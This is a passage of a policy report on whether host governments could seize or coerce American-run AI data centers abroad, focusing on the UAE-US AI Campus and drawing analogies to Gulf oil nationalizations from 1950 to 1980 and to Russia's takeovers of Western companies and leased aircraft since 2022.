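# Seizure and Coercion of Foreign-Operated AI Data Centers by Host States

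## What a host state could take, and who controls an AI data center abroad

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. Companies use it to train AI models and to run those models for customers. American companies own, operate or rent many such facilities outside the United States, within reach of the police, courts and regulators of another government, the host state. The home state, usually the United States, is the one whose companies own or operate the facility or supply its chips and models. The operator is the company that runs the facility day to day, and it may be neither the owner nor the user of the computing power.

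A host state could send officials and police into an American-run AI campus and take the gatehouse in minutes. It is much less clear whether it would then have a working AI facility or a warehouse of machines that nobody on the site can start.

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of any government seizing an AI data center. The closest events are acts of war. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) opens with one from March 2026, in which Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. Nobody took possession of the facilities, so evidence about seizure has to come from other property that states have taken, such as oil concessions, companies, leased aircraft and weapons.

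### Six layers of control

Control of a data center divides into at least six layers, and the party that holds one often does not hold the next. Contracts differ from site to site, but the usual pattern looks like this:

| Layer | A US cloud company operates | A host-state company operates | A joint venture operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | The US company's local subsidiary, or a local landlord | The host-state company | Usually the host-state partner |
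| Power and cooling | The US company on site; local utilities beyond the fence | The host-state company and local utilities | The host-state partner and local utilities |
| Chips | The US company | The host-state company, within US export rules | Whichever partner bought them |
| Firmware and software | The chip supplier and the US company | The chip supplier for firmware; the operator for much of the rest | The chip supplier and, usually, the US partner |
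| Model weights | The US company or its customers | The model's developer, or the operator if the model is its own | Usually the US developer |
| Staff | The US company, subject to local visas and labor law | The host-state company | Both partners |

Who owns the building and the equipment on site depends on the operator, but in all three cases the site is on the host state's territory and depends on local utilities. Even an American company that owns its building normally gets its electricity from a local grid. Brookings warns that saboteurs can take large computing clusters offline by disabling cooling systems, transformers or generators. A host state could get the same result by cutting power at a substation, without entering the campus.

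Chips are the part of a data center that a government could carry away. Standalone processors such as Nvidia's H100 are portable enough to smuggle, according to Brookings, while Cerebras's much larger WSE-3 is far harder to steal. Using the chips also requires software. Firmware, the low-level software stored on a chip or board, has to run before the hardware works, and the supplier writes and updates it from abroad. Other software is needed to make thousands of chips work as one machine.

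Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever can read them can run the model. Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, observe that weights which cost billions of dollars to produce fit into a few terabytes. This makes them comparatively easy to steal. Unlike the physical layers, they are also easy to keep off a site or, with a little warning, to erase from it. Patel and his co-authors want weights kept inside secure enclaves (sealed-off hardware that a tenant's software cannot touch), with limits on how fast data can leave. These measures work better against a network thief or a bribed insider than against a government that holds the whole building and has months to work on it.

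Staff can simply leave, unless the host state stops them at the airport.

### Who operates data centers outside the United States

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available count, using public information on 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of recorded investment. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of their value. Among projects with reported AI uses, they operated 27 percent of the projects and 56 percent of the value. Chinese companies operated 5 percent of the value of all projects, and companies from the host state only 11 percent.

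The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the value. Without that portion, the American share rises to about three-quarters. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf deals of 2025, and investment value is a rough measure of computing power.

Richardson and colleagues estimate how much of the world's computing capacity American law could reach. They take an industry estimate that 54 percent of capacity is on US soil and add the 48 percent of the remainder that American companies operate, which gives 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76 percent. They rely on two principles of international law. The territorial principle gives a state jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, and the nationality principle gives it jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. American law can therefore reach a data center in another country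 through its American operator.

A hook is much weaker than control, as the researchers stress. They say that whether a legal claim gives a state actual control of a facility depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements. If the host state's officers seized a data center, the home state would still have a valid claim on the company, but the company would no longer run the site. The researchers also count any company that provides cloud services from a site as an operator, even if another firm runs the building, so some of that 48 percent may be American tenants of local landlords.

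### From seizure to quiet pressure

*Seizure* means a host state taking physical or managerial control of a facility without the operator's free consent. For example, police might escort the American shift managers off the site and a ministry appointee might replace them.

*Expropriation* is the taking of foreign-owned property by a state. International law allows it only under certain conditions, including compensation. A decree that transferred a data center campus to a state company and offered the owners payment would be expropriation, even if the same engineers kept running the site.

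*Creeping expropriation* is a series of measures that together deprive the owner of control or value, without a single decree. For example, a government might double the electricity tariff, then stop renewing engineers' visas, then demand a local majority shareholder, until the American owner sells for whatever it can get.

*Requisition* is the compulsory use of private property in an emergency, usually for a limited time. For example, a defense ministry might requisition half of a cluster for military work until a war ends.

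In *coerced access*, the operator stays formally in charge but gives the host state access under pressure. For example, an official might mention that the land lease is up for review and ask for an unrestricted account for the intelligence service, and the operator agrees.

Coerced access would be by far the hardest of these to detect, because nothing changes on paper and both parties have reason to keep quiet. The lack of any recorded seizure is therefore decent evidence that open takings haven't happened, but very poor evidence that coerced access hasn't.

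### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi raises most of these questions. The presidents of both countries attended its unveiling on May 15, 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the plan was for 5 gigawatts of data centers on 10 square miles. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus, and several American companies would help operate it. The two governments reserved the computing power for US "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, and for approved cloud providers. At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

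The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster whose American partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026 and that the later phases would probably be spread over several sites because of the war. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave 2026 as the expected start for the first 200 megawatts.

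Speed explains much of the attraction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a company should be willing to pay at least double US power prices to open a data center one year sooner. It ranks the United States and the UAE as the two most competitive countries, largely because big projects move fastest there. If war delayed projects in the UAE by a year and a half, the country would fall to fourth.

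Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. According to Patel and colleagues, one arm of the company, Khazna, runs the large data center sites, and another, Core42, runs the chips and sells computing time on them. Microsoft, G42's biggest customer, has invested $1.5 billion and has a seat on the board. For seizure, G42's ownership matters more than any contract, because the government would not need to physically enter the campus to get something from it when its own national security adviser already controls the builder.

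So far there is probably not much to take, compared with what is planned. The 2025 agreement, as Patel and colleagues describe it, guaranteed that G42 could import 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year, keeping a fifth and passing the rest to American companies. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes much slower progress. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. The one in Abu Dhabi would be one-fiftieth of the planned campus. Before July 2026 only a "first batch", of unstated size, had reached G42.

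### The July 2026 export rule

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in force since July 10, changed the terms by moving the UAE into Country Group A:5, a favored category that includes longstanding US allies. Exporters still need a license to ship advanced AI chips to the UAE unless every recipient and user is on an approved list. That list consists of UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

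Everyone on the list no longer needs a license, so the license conditions no longer apply to them. Just Security reports that earlier approvals included security and reporting requirements, and that limits on remote access from China existed only as license terms. It concludes that Washington now has less visibility into what happens to the chips and less legal authority over it.

The exemption for government agencies covers transfers within the country as well as imports. On a plain reading, a UAE ministry would not need a US license to receive an American tenant's chips, although separate US restrictions on particular end uses and end users would still apply. The exemption removes one violation that a seizure by the UAE government would otherwise involve, but it does not make the seizure lawful in any other respect.

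The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027 unless the Commerce Department gives further notice. The department expects the two to have become US companies by then or to apply again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Such a sale would give Washington a basis for jurisdiction over G42 through the company's nationality, but the land, the power lines and most of the workforce would remain in the UAE. The sale would also change the legal character of any later taking, because it would affect foreign investors. Today, a taking would largely be a matter between the Emirati state and an Emirati company.

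### The tax threat and OpenAI's new agreements

On November 20, 2026, President Trump appeared to turn against the idea of American companies building data centers abroad. He said of these companies that "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them", and admitted that he had not told his own officials, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*. His only example was a project in Finland. His stated reason was that "China will take all of them", which could mean that China would seize the sites or only that it would win the business.

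It is unclear whether Trump's remarks about taxing US companies that build data centers abroad will lead to a policy. Congress holds the power to tax, as Bragg (2026) noted in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, and Trump did not say whether the administration would ask for a law. A day later, Stan (2026), in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, found the remarks in a White House summary but no release setting out a policy. It is also unclear whether such a tax would apply in Abu Dhabi, where G42 is the builder and the American companies are partners and tenants. The tax would be hard to reconcile with a rule that, four months earlier, had made it easier for eight American companies to equip data centers in the UAE.

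OpenAI has strengthened its ties with the host state. In *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, Lee (2026) reported new agreements with the Abu Dhabi government, its sovereign investment institutions and energy companies, and said regional funds were discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A host state that is also a customer and a shareholder can put pressure on an operator in ways that don't involve the data center, but it would also lose money if the operator were harmed.

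### The seizure worry and the case against it

In the essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) expected the clusters then being planned to train and run AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Aschenbrenner argued that building them in Middle Eastern dictatorships created an irreversible risk. The rulers might steal the weights, which is easier with physical access to the machines. They might seize the data centers to build AGI themselves once the race intensified. Even if they did neither, they could use the implicit threat in every negotiation. Aschenbrenner compared the situation to American dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s, and an AGI data center abroad to nuclear weapons built and stored abroad.

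The passage is short and asserts the danger more than it argues for it. It does not explain how a government would keep a seized cluster running, or why it would risk its relations with Washington. The passage also did not do well as a forecast of American policy. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

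Brookings published a more measured paper on the subject in August 2026, funded in part by Google's charitable arm. The paper names four concerns: the concentration of valuable chips and weights in one place, the host state's legal power to compel disclosure or alter operations, long-term dependency, and physical attack. It does not list outright seizure. The closest concern is dependency, because relocation would be costly and a host state could use that in a diplomatic dispute. Brookings adds that the danger varies with who operates the facility, what work it does and how closely the host state's aims match American ones. The paper is the first in a series and does not yet estimate how likely any of these risks are.

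Patel and colleagues instead see the Gulf deals as making Abu Dhabi and Riyadh dependent on American hardware and software before Huawei has enough chips to export. This view has some merit. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to American chips, and it has made large investments that the United States could act against, including Core42's operations in Texas and New York. Seizing a data center would put those investments and all future chip deliveries at risk.

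But the argument was conditional on Washington enforcing tight security protocols, and the July rule dropped the license terms that had served that purpose. It also depends on the host state continuing to want the next shipment. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, a government might care little about chips due in two years if it were convinced that the cluster already on its soil was enough to build a decisive AI system. It could easily be wrong, because the cluster would still need spare parts, software updates and people who knew how to run it.

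## How Gulf states took over foreign oil concessions, 1950 to 1980

Foreign companies ran almost all of the oil industry around the Persian Gulf in 1950, but the region's governments owned most of it by 1980. Iran took over its entire oil industry at once in 1951 and soon was selling almost none of its oil. Most of the other governments took over in stages, kept selling oil and grew rich.

The companies held their rights under concessions. In a concession, a government gave one company the exclusive right to produce oil in a defined area for a set number of years, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Oil Agreements in Iran*. The company carried the financial risk, sold the oil as it liked and paid the government agreed sums.

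### Half the profits

The first big change gave the Saudi government a larger share of oil profits but left ownership unchanged. Aramco, owned by four American oil companies, had invested $400 million in Saudi Arabia and raised output 46-fold in a decade. In November 1950 King Ibn Saud decreed an income tax that would take half of Aramco's profits, Time magazine reported in January 1951. The company's lawyers argued for two months that the decree broke its 1933 agreement with the government. The Saudi finance minister replied that even the United States had to raise taxes now and then. On December 30 Aramco agreed to split its profits evenly with the government.

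The US government in effect paid to keep its oil companies in Saudi Arabia. Funkhouser's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1951) records figures for 1950 that an Aramco executive privately gave the State Department. After expenses and a small US tax bill, $220 million was left, of which Saudi Arabia got $110 million, including $44 million from two new taxes. The executive said those taxes virtually eliminated what Aramco owed in US tax. The Christian Science Monitor's *An Enduring Handshake* says the money therefore came from the US Treasury and not from the companies, and that the State Department saw this as an easy way to support the kingdom.

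Aramco and Ibn Saud had both learned from Mexico's expropriation of American oil companies in 1938. Aramco remembered the resentment that had led to it, and Ibn Saud knew that Mexican output had plummeted afterward. The even split of profits spread quickly. When Iraq's prime minister warned in 1951 that he might nationalize the Iraq Petroleum Company, the company offered him the same split within 24 hours, according to Time.

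### Why Iran's oil stopped in 1951

The British government owned a majority of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP. In 1947 the company paid £16.8 million in British tax and £7.1 million in royalties and taxes to Iran. Its refinery at Abadan was Britain's biggest single overseas asset, according to FCDO Historians' *What the Butler saw* (2022). The company offered better royalties in 1949, but Iran's parliament never approved them, and after the Saudi deal no Iranian politician could accept less than an even split. In March 1951 parliament voted to nationalize the industry. Mohammad Mossadeq, who had led the campaign, became prime minister, and a new National Iranian Oil Company took over the fields and the refinery.

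Iran's oil output fell from 664,000 barrels a day in 1950 to 20,000 in 1952, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica. Yearly totals from Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) imply about 29,000 barrels a day for 1952.

Britain decided to close the Abadan refinery and withdraw every British employee. Rohan Butler's official history, *Britain and the Abadan Crisis, 1950-51*, ranks this among the most serious decisions of any postwar British government. All but a handful of the 3,500 British oilmen went home, according to Time's *Iran: Darkness in Abadan*. In June 1951, Time had predicted that Iranians could perhaps keep the existing wells going but could do only makeshift work at the refinery, which included an intricate cracking plant set up by American engineers.

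Buyers also stayed away, for reasons described in *Multinational Oil Corporations and U.S. Foreign Policy*, a 1975 report by the US Senate Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations. Anglo-Iranian put notices in the world's major newspapers threatening to sue anyone who bought the oil. It carried out the threat at least once, when a British court in Aden ruled that the cargo of the tanker *Rose Mary* still belonged to the company. The other large oil companies had their own concessions to protect and did not want Iran to profit from nationalization. In October 1952, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told colleagues that only those companies and Anglo-Iranian had enough tankers to move Iranian oil in volume.

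Of these losses, the loss of buyers probably did the most damage. In the first year Iran sold only 300 barrels abroad, to one Italian merchant ship, according to the foreign ministry. With sales that low, even a perfectly run refinery would have had to stop once its storage tanks were full. The West was able to replace Iranian oil, though Mossadeq's advisers had told him it could not. Iran had produced only about 6 percent of the world's oil in 1950, and by 1952 world output had grown by more than three times what Iran had lost.

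Britain did not use force to retake its refinery. Butler blamed this partly on the loss of India, which had reduced Britain's military reach, and partly on the United States, which had warned against using force as early as May 1951. In August 1953, a coup with American and British help removed Mossadeq.

Under the 1954 settlement, Iran owned the fields and the refinery, but a consortium of foreign companies ran them for the National Iranian Oil Company and split the profits evenly with the government. Anglo-Iranian held 40 percent of the consortium, five American companies together held another 40, Shell held 14 and a French company 6.

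The compensation Iran owed Anglo-Iranian for taking over its oil operations was the difference between the two sides' claims. The text in Henderson's *The Ambassador in Iran (Henderson) to the Department of State* (1954) credits Iran with £51 million that the rejected 1949 terms would have paid it. After that deduction, Iran owed £25 million ($70 million), payable over ten years without interest. Anglo-Iranian's competitors in the consortium agreed to pay it far more for access to Iranian oil, with $90 million due in the first year and up to $510 million to come out of later production.

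### From a quarter share to full ownership

The next demand was for "participation", meaning the state would buy part of the foreign company's local operation. Saudi oil minister Ahmad Zaki Yamani persuaded most members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, to ask for it in June 1971. Anthony Sampson's *The Seven Sisters* quotes a Shell director who compared the member states to labor unions, which settle wages and then ask for a say in management.

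Yamani and the companies reached agreement on October 5, 1972. According to the United Nations, the states would take 25 percent of each concession on January 1, 1973, and raise their share in stages to 51 percent in 1983. They would keep that share until the concessions expired, which in Abu Dhabi would be in 2014 and 2018. The Press' *Gulf oil pact* (1972) reported that the slow schedule would give the countries time to acquire the technical knowledge they needed. Meanwhile, the companies would go on marketing most of the oil.

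The price was harder to agree on. Libya and Iraq insisted on net book value, which is the original cost of the equipment minus depreciation and can be very little for old wells and pipelines. Yamani accepted "updated book value", which came out somewhat higher. The companies received nothing for the oil still underground, although that oil was the main reason for wanting the concessions. *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Irwin to President Nixon* (1972) called the compensation "not generous" but "not confiscatory", and predicted that consumer countries would see it as the best deal available to companies with little leverage.

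The ten-year schedule lasted about one year. Kuwait's government struggled to get the agreement through its National Assembly, where members wanted a larger share, and by 1973 British diplomats were already discussing shares of 51 and even 100 percent, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Oil affairs in Kuwait* (1973). Oil prices soared after the October 1973 war. Kuwait announced a 60 percent share on January 29, 1974, according to Historydraft's *1973 oil crisis*, and Saudi Arabia took 60 percent the same year.

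| State | Before 1974 | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 25% in 1973 | 60% in 1974, 100% in 1980 |
| Kuwait | 25% agreed for 1973 | 60% in 1974, 100% of the main company in 1976 |
| Qatar | 25% agreed for 1973 | Full ownership later in the 1970s |
| Abu Dhabi | 25% agreed for 1973 | A majority, with foreign partners keeping the rest |
| Iraq | Nationalized its northern fields in 1972 | Outside the gradual schedule |
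| Iran | Owner since 1951, full control in 1973 | Foreign companies as contractors and buyers |

Saudi Arabia's purchase of Aramco was quiet. The government's stake rose to 25, then 60, then 100 percent, according to Saudi Gazette. Saudi Aramco's *1980s* adds that the last step took financial effect from 1976, four years before it was completed. The American owners gave up all control on March 9, 1980, but the company stayed registered in the United States for another eight years (Wald, 2018, *Four decades that changed a company and a country*).

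In Kuwait, BP and Gulf Oil sold their joint company but continued to supply technical services and personnel in return for fees and access to oil, according to Country Studies' *Oil Industry*. A smaller American company, Aminoil, could not agree with the government on the value of its assets. Kuwait nationalized it in 1977 and paid the value its own officials had estimated.

Iran took over management of its oil operations by threatening not to renew a contract. In early 1973 it told the consortium of foreign oil companies that unless they agreed on new terms, the 1954 agreement would end in 1979 and they would become ordinary buyers. The companies gave up management and instead became privileged buyers for 20 years. A service company they set up continued to do technical work under a five-year contract, and they received a discount of 22 cents a barrel for this and for helping to finance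 new investment.

### Why the later takeovers worked

The foreign engineers mostly stayed, because the new owners paid them to. More local people could also do the work. Kuwait had founded a national oil company in 1960, partly because BP and Gulf would not put a Kuwaiti on their joint company's board. In 1968 the national company finished a refinery that lost money until engineers fixed its technical problems, but the company also trained Kuwaitis to manage an oil company. In Saudi Arabia the foreign owners did much of the training themselves. Aramco had about 3,400 employees and apprentices in training programs in 1973.

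The oil market had also shifted in favor of the producing states. Iran earned $16.2 billion from 15.5 billion barrels between 1955 and 1973, or about $1.05 a barrel. From 1974 to 1978 it earned $104 billion from 10.3 billion barrels, or about $10.10 a barrel. A company that refused to deal with a nationalizing government in 1975 would have given up oil that its competitors badly wanted.

Iraq helps separate these causes because it nationalized its northern fields in 1972, before prices jumped. By October it had an austerity program, and it had not received all of the Arab aid it was promised or the loan Saudi Arabia had promised. But the companies held off suing buyers of the oil because they did not want a fight with Iraq while trying to complete the wider Gulf agreement. Iraq had a hard year but did not collapse as Iran had. This suggests that the market made a takeover much easier to endure,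 and that a takeover was possible only because the companies chose not to enforce a boycott.

Abu Dhabi took a majority stake and left the rest with the foreign companies. It had begun exporting oil only in 1962 and had very few trained nationals, so it probably needed foreign engineers more than Kuwait did. A minority stake also gives foreign companies more reason to keep investing and send their better people than a flat service fee does. This precedent is encouraging for the American companies now planning to work in the emirate, but Abu Dhabi kept its partners because they were useful, and it could still have decided to take their remaining share.

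### The obsolescing bargain

The usual explanation for this history is the obsolescing bargain, which comes from the economist Raymond Vernon's book *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) calls it the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments.

Before an oil company invests, it can go elsewhere. It has the money and the skills, and nobody knows whether there is oil, so the government offers generous terms to attract it. Once the company has found oil and built its wells and pipelines, it cannot move them. The profits are now visible, and the original terms start to look unfair. Local staff also learn the business. The government can then demand more, and the company will agree as long as staying is more profitable than leaving. After a few rounds of demands, the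 company may have little left to concede except ownership.

In 1950, it made sense for Aramco to sign an agreement to split its profits evenly with Saudi Arabia. By Time's estimate, the company would keep about $90 million of that year's profits after the split. If it had left, it would have lost that income every year, along with most of the $400 million it had already invested.

Iran's nationalization of its oil industry in 1951 fits the model badly. Anglo-Iranian had been producing there for about four decades and had an enormous refinery that it could not move, so Iran should have been in a very strong position. Iran lost because the company and its allies still controlled the tankers, the customers and the other sources of oil, all of them outside Iran. A government can seize a plant and still lose if the plant depends on something abroad.

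The timing also fits the model poorly. Iraq, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi all took large shares within a few years of one another, although their oil industries were of very different ages. If the age of a concession were the deciding factor, governments would have taken over the old ones long before the new ones. The change in the world oil market, and each government's knowledge of what its neighbors had just won, explain the timing better than sunk capital does.

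Companies can slow a takeover by supporting one another or by investing in stages. In 1972 Libya, which had over $3 billion in foreign reserves, tried to force terms on Bunker Hunt, a vulnerable American company, hoping to isolate the others one by one. Irwin expected the other companies to back Hunt through an agreement to share supplies. When a company invests in stages, a government that pushes too hard would lose the next stage.

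### Oil fields and AI campuses

Some of this history applies directly to AI data centers. Buildings, substations and cooling plants are as immovable as a refinery. Abu Dhabi already has considerable local expertise, since G42 runs large data centers there, and in that respect it resembles Kuwait in 1976 much more than Iran in 1951. Several American companies will use the campus, so a government could press the weakest of them first, as Libya did. The campus is planned to grow in phases, so the American side can still hold back most of the chips.

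The analogy with oil fails for chips because they lose value quickly. Kuwait's government could wait to sell its oil. It believed that oil left in the ground was worth more to future generations than money in foreign securities, and it capped production. A seized cluster left idle would be worth less every month, because newer chips do the same work with less electricity. The company would therefore regain bargaining power with each new generation of hardware, as long as the host wanted it. Chip supply is also concentrated in a few companies, and a supplier can withhold software updates from abroad, whereas nobody in London could shut off an oil field remotely.

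This also changes when a takeover would make sense. The Gulf states did well by moving slowly, but chips delivered at the start of a ten-year schedule like the 1972 one would be nearly worthless by the end. A government that wanted the computing power would do best to act soon after a large delivery. Compensation at book value would be fairly high at that point but would fall quickly as the chips aged. If a company wrote off $10 billion of chips evenly over five years, their book value after three years would be $4 billion.

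Customers can move computing work to another country over a network if there is spare capacity there. This is easier than replacing Iranian oil was, and it weakens a host state's ability to coerce foreign customers. But a boycott would also hurt the host less. Iran needed foreign buyers because it could not use 664,000 barrels a day itself. A government that seized a cluster to train its own models, or to run them for its army, would not need foreign buyers. There would also be no equivalent of the *Rose Mary* ruling, because there would be no cargo to bring before a foreign court.

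### Participation where the host already owns the site

In 1972, participation meant that Gulf states bought into a business that foreigners owned. The Abu Dhabi campus already has an Emirati builder, so it starts roughly where Kuwait was in 1976, when Kuwait owned its oil industry and paid BP and Gulf Oil for their skills. The UAE therefore has much less reason to nationalize anything.

Kuwait owned the oil and could hire the foreign companies' skills elsewhere if necessary. In Abu Dhabi's AI data centers, the host has the land and electricity, but foreigners supply the chips and the best models. Pressure for a better deal would therefore probably be about the use of the machines.

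The most likely demand is for a larger share of the computing power. Iran's 1973 agreement reserved 200,000 barrels a day for the state to export, rising to 1.5 million by 1981. The 2025 chip agreement already lets G42 keep a fifth of the chips imported under it, and the UAE could ask for two-fifths. It could also ask for higher rents, more Emirati engineers in senior jobs, or shares in the American AI companies themselves.

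A demand for model weights would be more serious, and it has no close equivalent in the oil industry. A state that took a larger share of the oil left the company with less, while a developer whose weights were copied would keep everything except control over who else could run the model.

Host states would naturally make such demands when agreements come up for renewal. Iran won control in 1973 by using a 1979 expiry date as leverage, and a landlord can do much the same with a lease. Washington has its own deadline in April 2027, when G42's license exemption is due to expire.

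## Russia's takeover of Western companies and leased aircraft since 2022

The Gulf governments took decades to gain control of their oil, and for most of that time they wanted the foreign companies to stay. Russia has moved much faster since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It took over Western power plants, dairies and breweries by replacing their managers, and it kept more than 400 leased airliners after their foreign owners asked for them back.

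### Temporary management

On April 25, 2023, President Vladimir Putin signed Decree No. 302, which lets the state put property owned by people and companies from "unfriendly" countries under "temporary management", usually by the Federal Agency for State Property Management (Rosimushchestvo). According to *Tit for tat continues* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the manager has all the rights of an owner except the right to sell or otherwise dispose of the property. It can therefore vote a company's shares and dismiss its directors.

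Only the president can begin or end temporary management. The manager's costs are paid out of the property's income, according to the law firm Lidings in *Temporary Asset Management Was Introduced in Response to the Restriction of Rights*.

Russian officials denied that this was nationalization. Rosimushchestvo said the decree "does not deprive owners of their assets" and that the owner only lost the right to make management decisions, Daily Sabah reported. Owners did keep legal title, but an owner who can't choose the managers, and can't sell without the president's permission, has little left except a legal claim.

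Russia officially justified the takeovers as retaliation. Western governments had frozen much of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022, and the head of the state-owned bank VTB suggested managing companies such as Fortum until the West lifted its sanctions.

### Fortum, Danone and Carlsberg

The decree applied immediately to the Russian power companies of Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper. Each company had a new director the next day. The two men had been managers at Rosneft, the state oil company, until then, according to OSW (2023), a Polish research institute.

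Fortum decided in 2022 to leave Russia, and in 2023 it wrote off everything it owned there. It began an investment treaty case against Russia in 2024, which is still listed as pending in a United Nations database (UNCTAD, *Fortum v. Russia (I)*). In August 2025, Fortum learned from Russian media that the state had taken another of its subsidiaries, which did maintenance work for the power business (Fortum, 2025). The state had already been running that business for more than two years.

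The French food company Danone began trying to transfer its Russian dairy business to a new owner in October 2022. In July 2023 Putin placed the business under temporary management. It soon had a new name, H&N, and a new head, Yakub Zakriyev, a deputy prime minister of Chechnya and nephew of its leader, Ramzan Kadyrov. Interfax's *Danone obtains clearance to sell Russian assets* cites a Russian newspaper report that Zakriyev was interested in buying the business. Putin canceled the temporary management in March 2024, and Danone received approval to sell to a company from Tatarstan instead. Danone put its total loss at €1.2 billion.

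The Danish brewer Carlsberg employed 8,400 people in Russia and announced in March 2022 that it would leave, according to Fortune's *After ‘exhausting all options’ Carlsberg finally sells off its controversial Russian business* (2024). The state took over its subsidiary, Baltika Breweries, in the same month as Danone's business. Carlsberg responded by ending Baltika's licenses to make Carlsberg's brands, but a court invalidated the terminations in December 2023, according to Food Business MEA's *Carlsberg finalizes exit from Russia with sale of Baltika Breweries*.

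A year later Putin ended the state's management of Baltika, and a company owned by two of its longtime employees bought it. Carlsberg received about 2.3 billion Danish kroner ($320 million), according to Interfax (2025), and kept its businesses in Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan. Carlsberg had written off nearly $1 billion, and its chief executive called the sale "the best achievable outcome".

All three companies were already trying to leave Russia when the state intervened, Danone for nine months and Carlsberg for sixteen. A company that announces its departure and then spends a year looking for a buyer gives the host state a reason to act and time to do so.

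Danone and Carlsberg received some money for their Russian businesses, but Fortum, which owned power plants, received nothing. A government at war probably cares more about electricity than about yogurt and beer, and an AI data center would be closer to a power plant in this respect.

### The price of leaving

Most Western companies that left Russia sold their businesses without ever being put under a temporary manager, but the government had to approve the sales. At the time of Danone's deal, the government required a discount of at least 50 percent from market value, according to FoodBev, which cites a letter putting Danone's discount at 56 percent. Brauwelt reported that the required discount was 60 percent by late 2024. The state also took part of the sale price for its budget, a charge the US government called an "exit tax".

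A business worth $100 million could thus sell for at most $50 million under the earlier rule and $40 million under the later one, before the levy. The threat of temporary management made these terms easier to impose, because an owner who held out for a better price might lose control of the business, as Fortum did.

A host state could do the same to a data center's owner without sending anyone to the site, by requiring approval for any sale and rejecting every buyer except a local one offering half the value. This would be creeping expropriation, though each refusal would look like ordinary regulation.

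### Google's bankruptcy

Google lost its Russian subsidiary through fines and frozen accounts. Silicon UK's *Google Russia Declared Bankrupt After Bank Account Seizure* reports that bailiffs seized 7.7 billion rubles from the subsidiary in May 2022 to collect Russia's first fine based on a company's annual turnover. Google said the office could no longer pay employees or suppliers. The subsidiary filed for bankruptcy. Its staff, some of whom Russian officials had threatened in 2021, moved abroad or left the company.

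A Moscow court declared Google's Russian subsidiary bankrupt in October 2023. By then it owed 53.6 billion rubles, more than a third of it in taxes, according to Meduza's *Google’s Russian subsidiary bankrupted, company assets to be auctioned off* (2023). It had reported assets of 3.5 billion rubles when it filed for bankruptcy.

The Russian state got some cash and the contents of Google's Moscow office, but not Google's search engine or YouTube, which had never depended on that office. Data Center Dynamics' *Google Russia files for bankruptcy, moves staff out of Moscow* reported that Google kept offering its free services in Russia after the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy.

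### A temporary manager in a data center

A decree like Russia's would suit a government that wanted to take a data center without admitting it. An official could take over the local subsidiary overnight while the engineers and power supplier stayed the same. The owner would keep legal title, so the government could argue for years that it owed no compensation. The government could also return the site if relations improved.

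The new manager would control only what the local company controlled, which might not include the passwords and software licenses that the parent company manages from the United States.

In the dispute over Carlsberg's brands, the Russian brewery already had the equipment, workers and beer, so it needed only a local court's ruling that it could keep using the labels. A local court could do less for a seized data center, because it could not make an American chip supplier send firmware updates.

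### How Russia kept the leased planes

In April 2022 Russia had 1,287 passenger planes, 817 of them foreign-made, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023), an investigation by exiled Russian journalists. The foreign-made planes carried 95 percent of passenger traffic, and airlines leased 700 of them from companies abroad. The business daily Vedomosti puts the number of leased planes at 515, according to Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026). The difference may be due to planes that Russian leasing firms owned through companies abroad.

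After the invasion, the European Union banned the supply of civilian aircraft and parts to Russia, along with aircraft maintenance and insurance. The United States began requiring a license for aircraft and parts on February 24, 2022. It later barred major Russian airlines from transactions covered by its export rules, including purchases of American goods from third countries, according to BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces those rules. The leasing companies demanded their planes back and recovered some. Others were seized abroad or bought out, but 407 remained.

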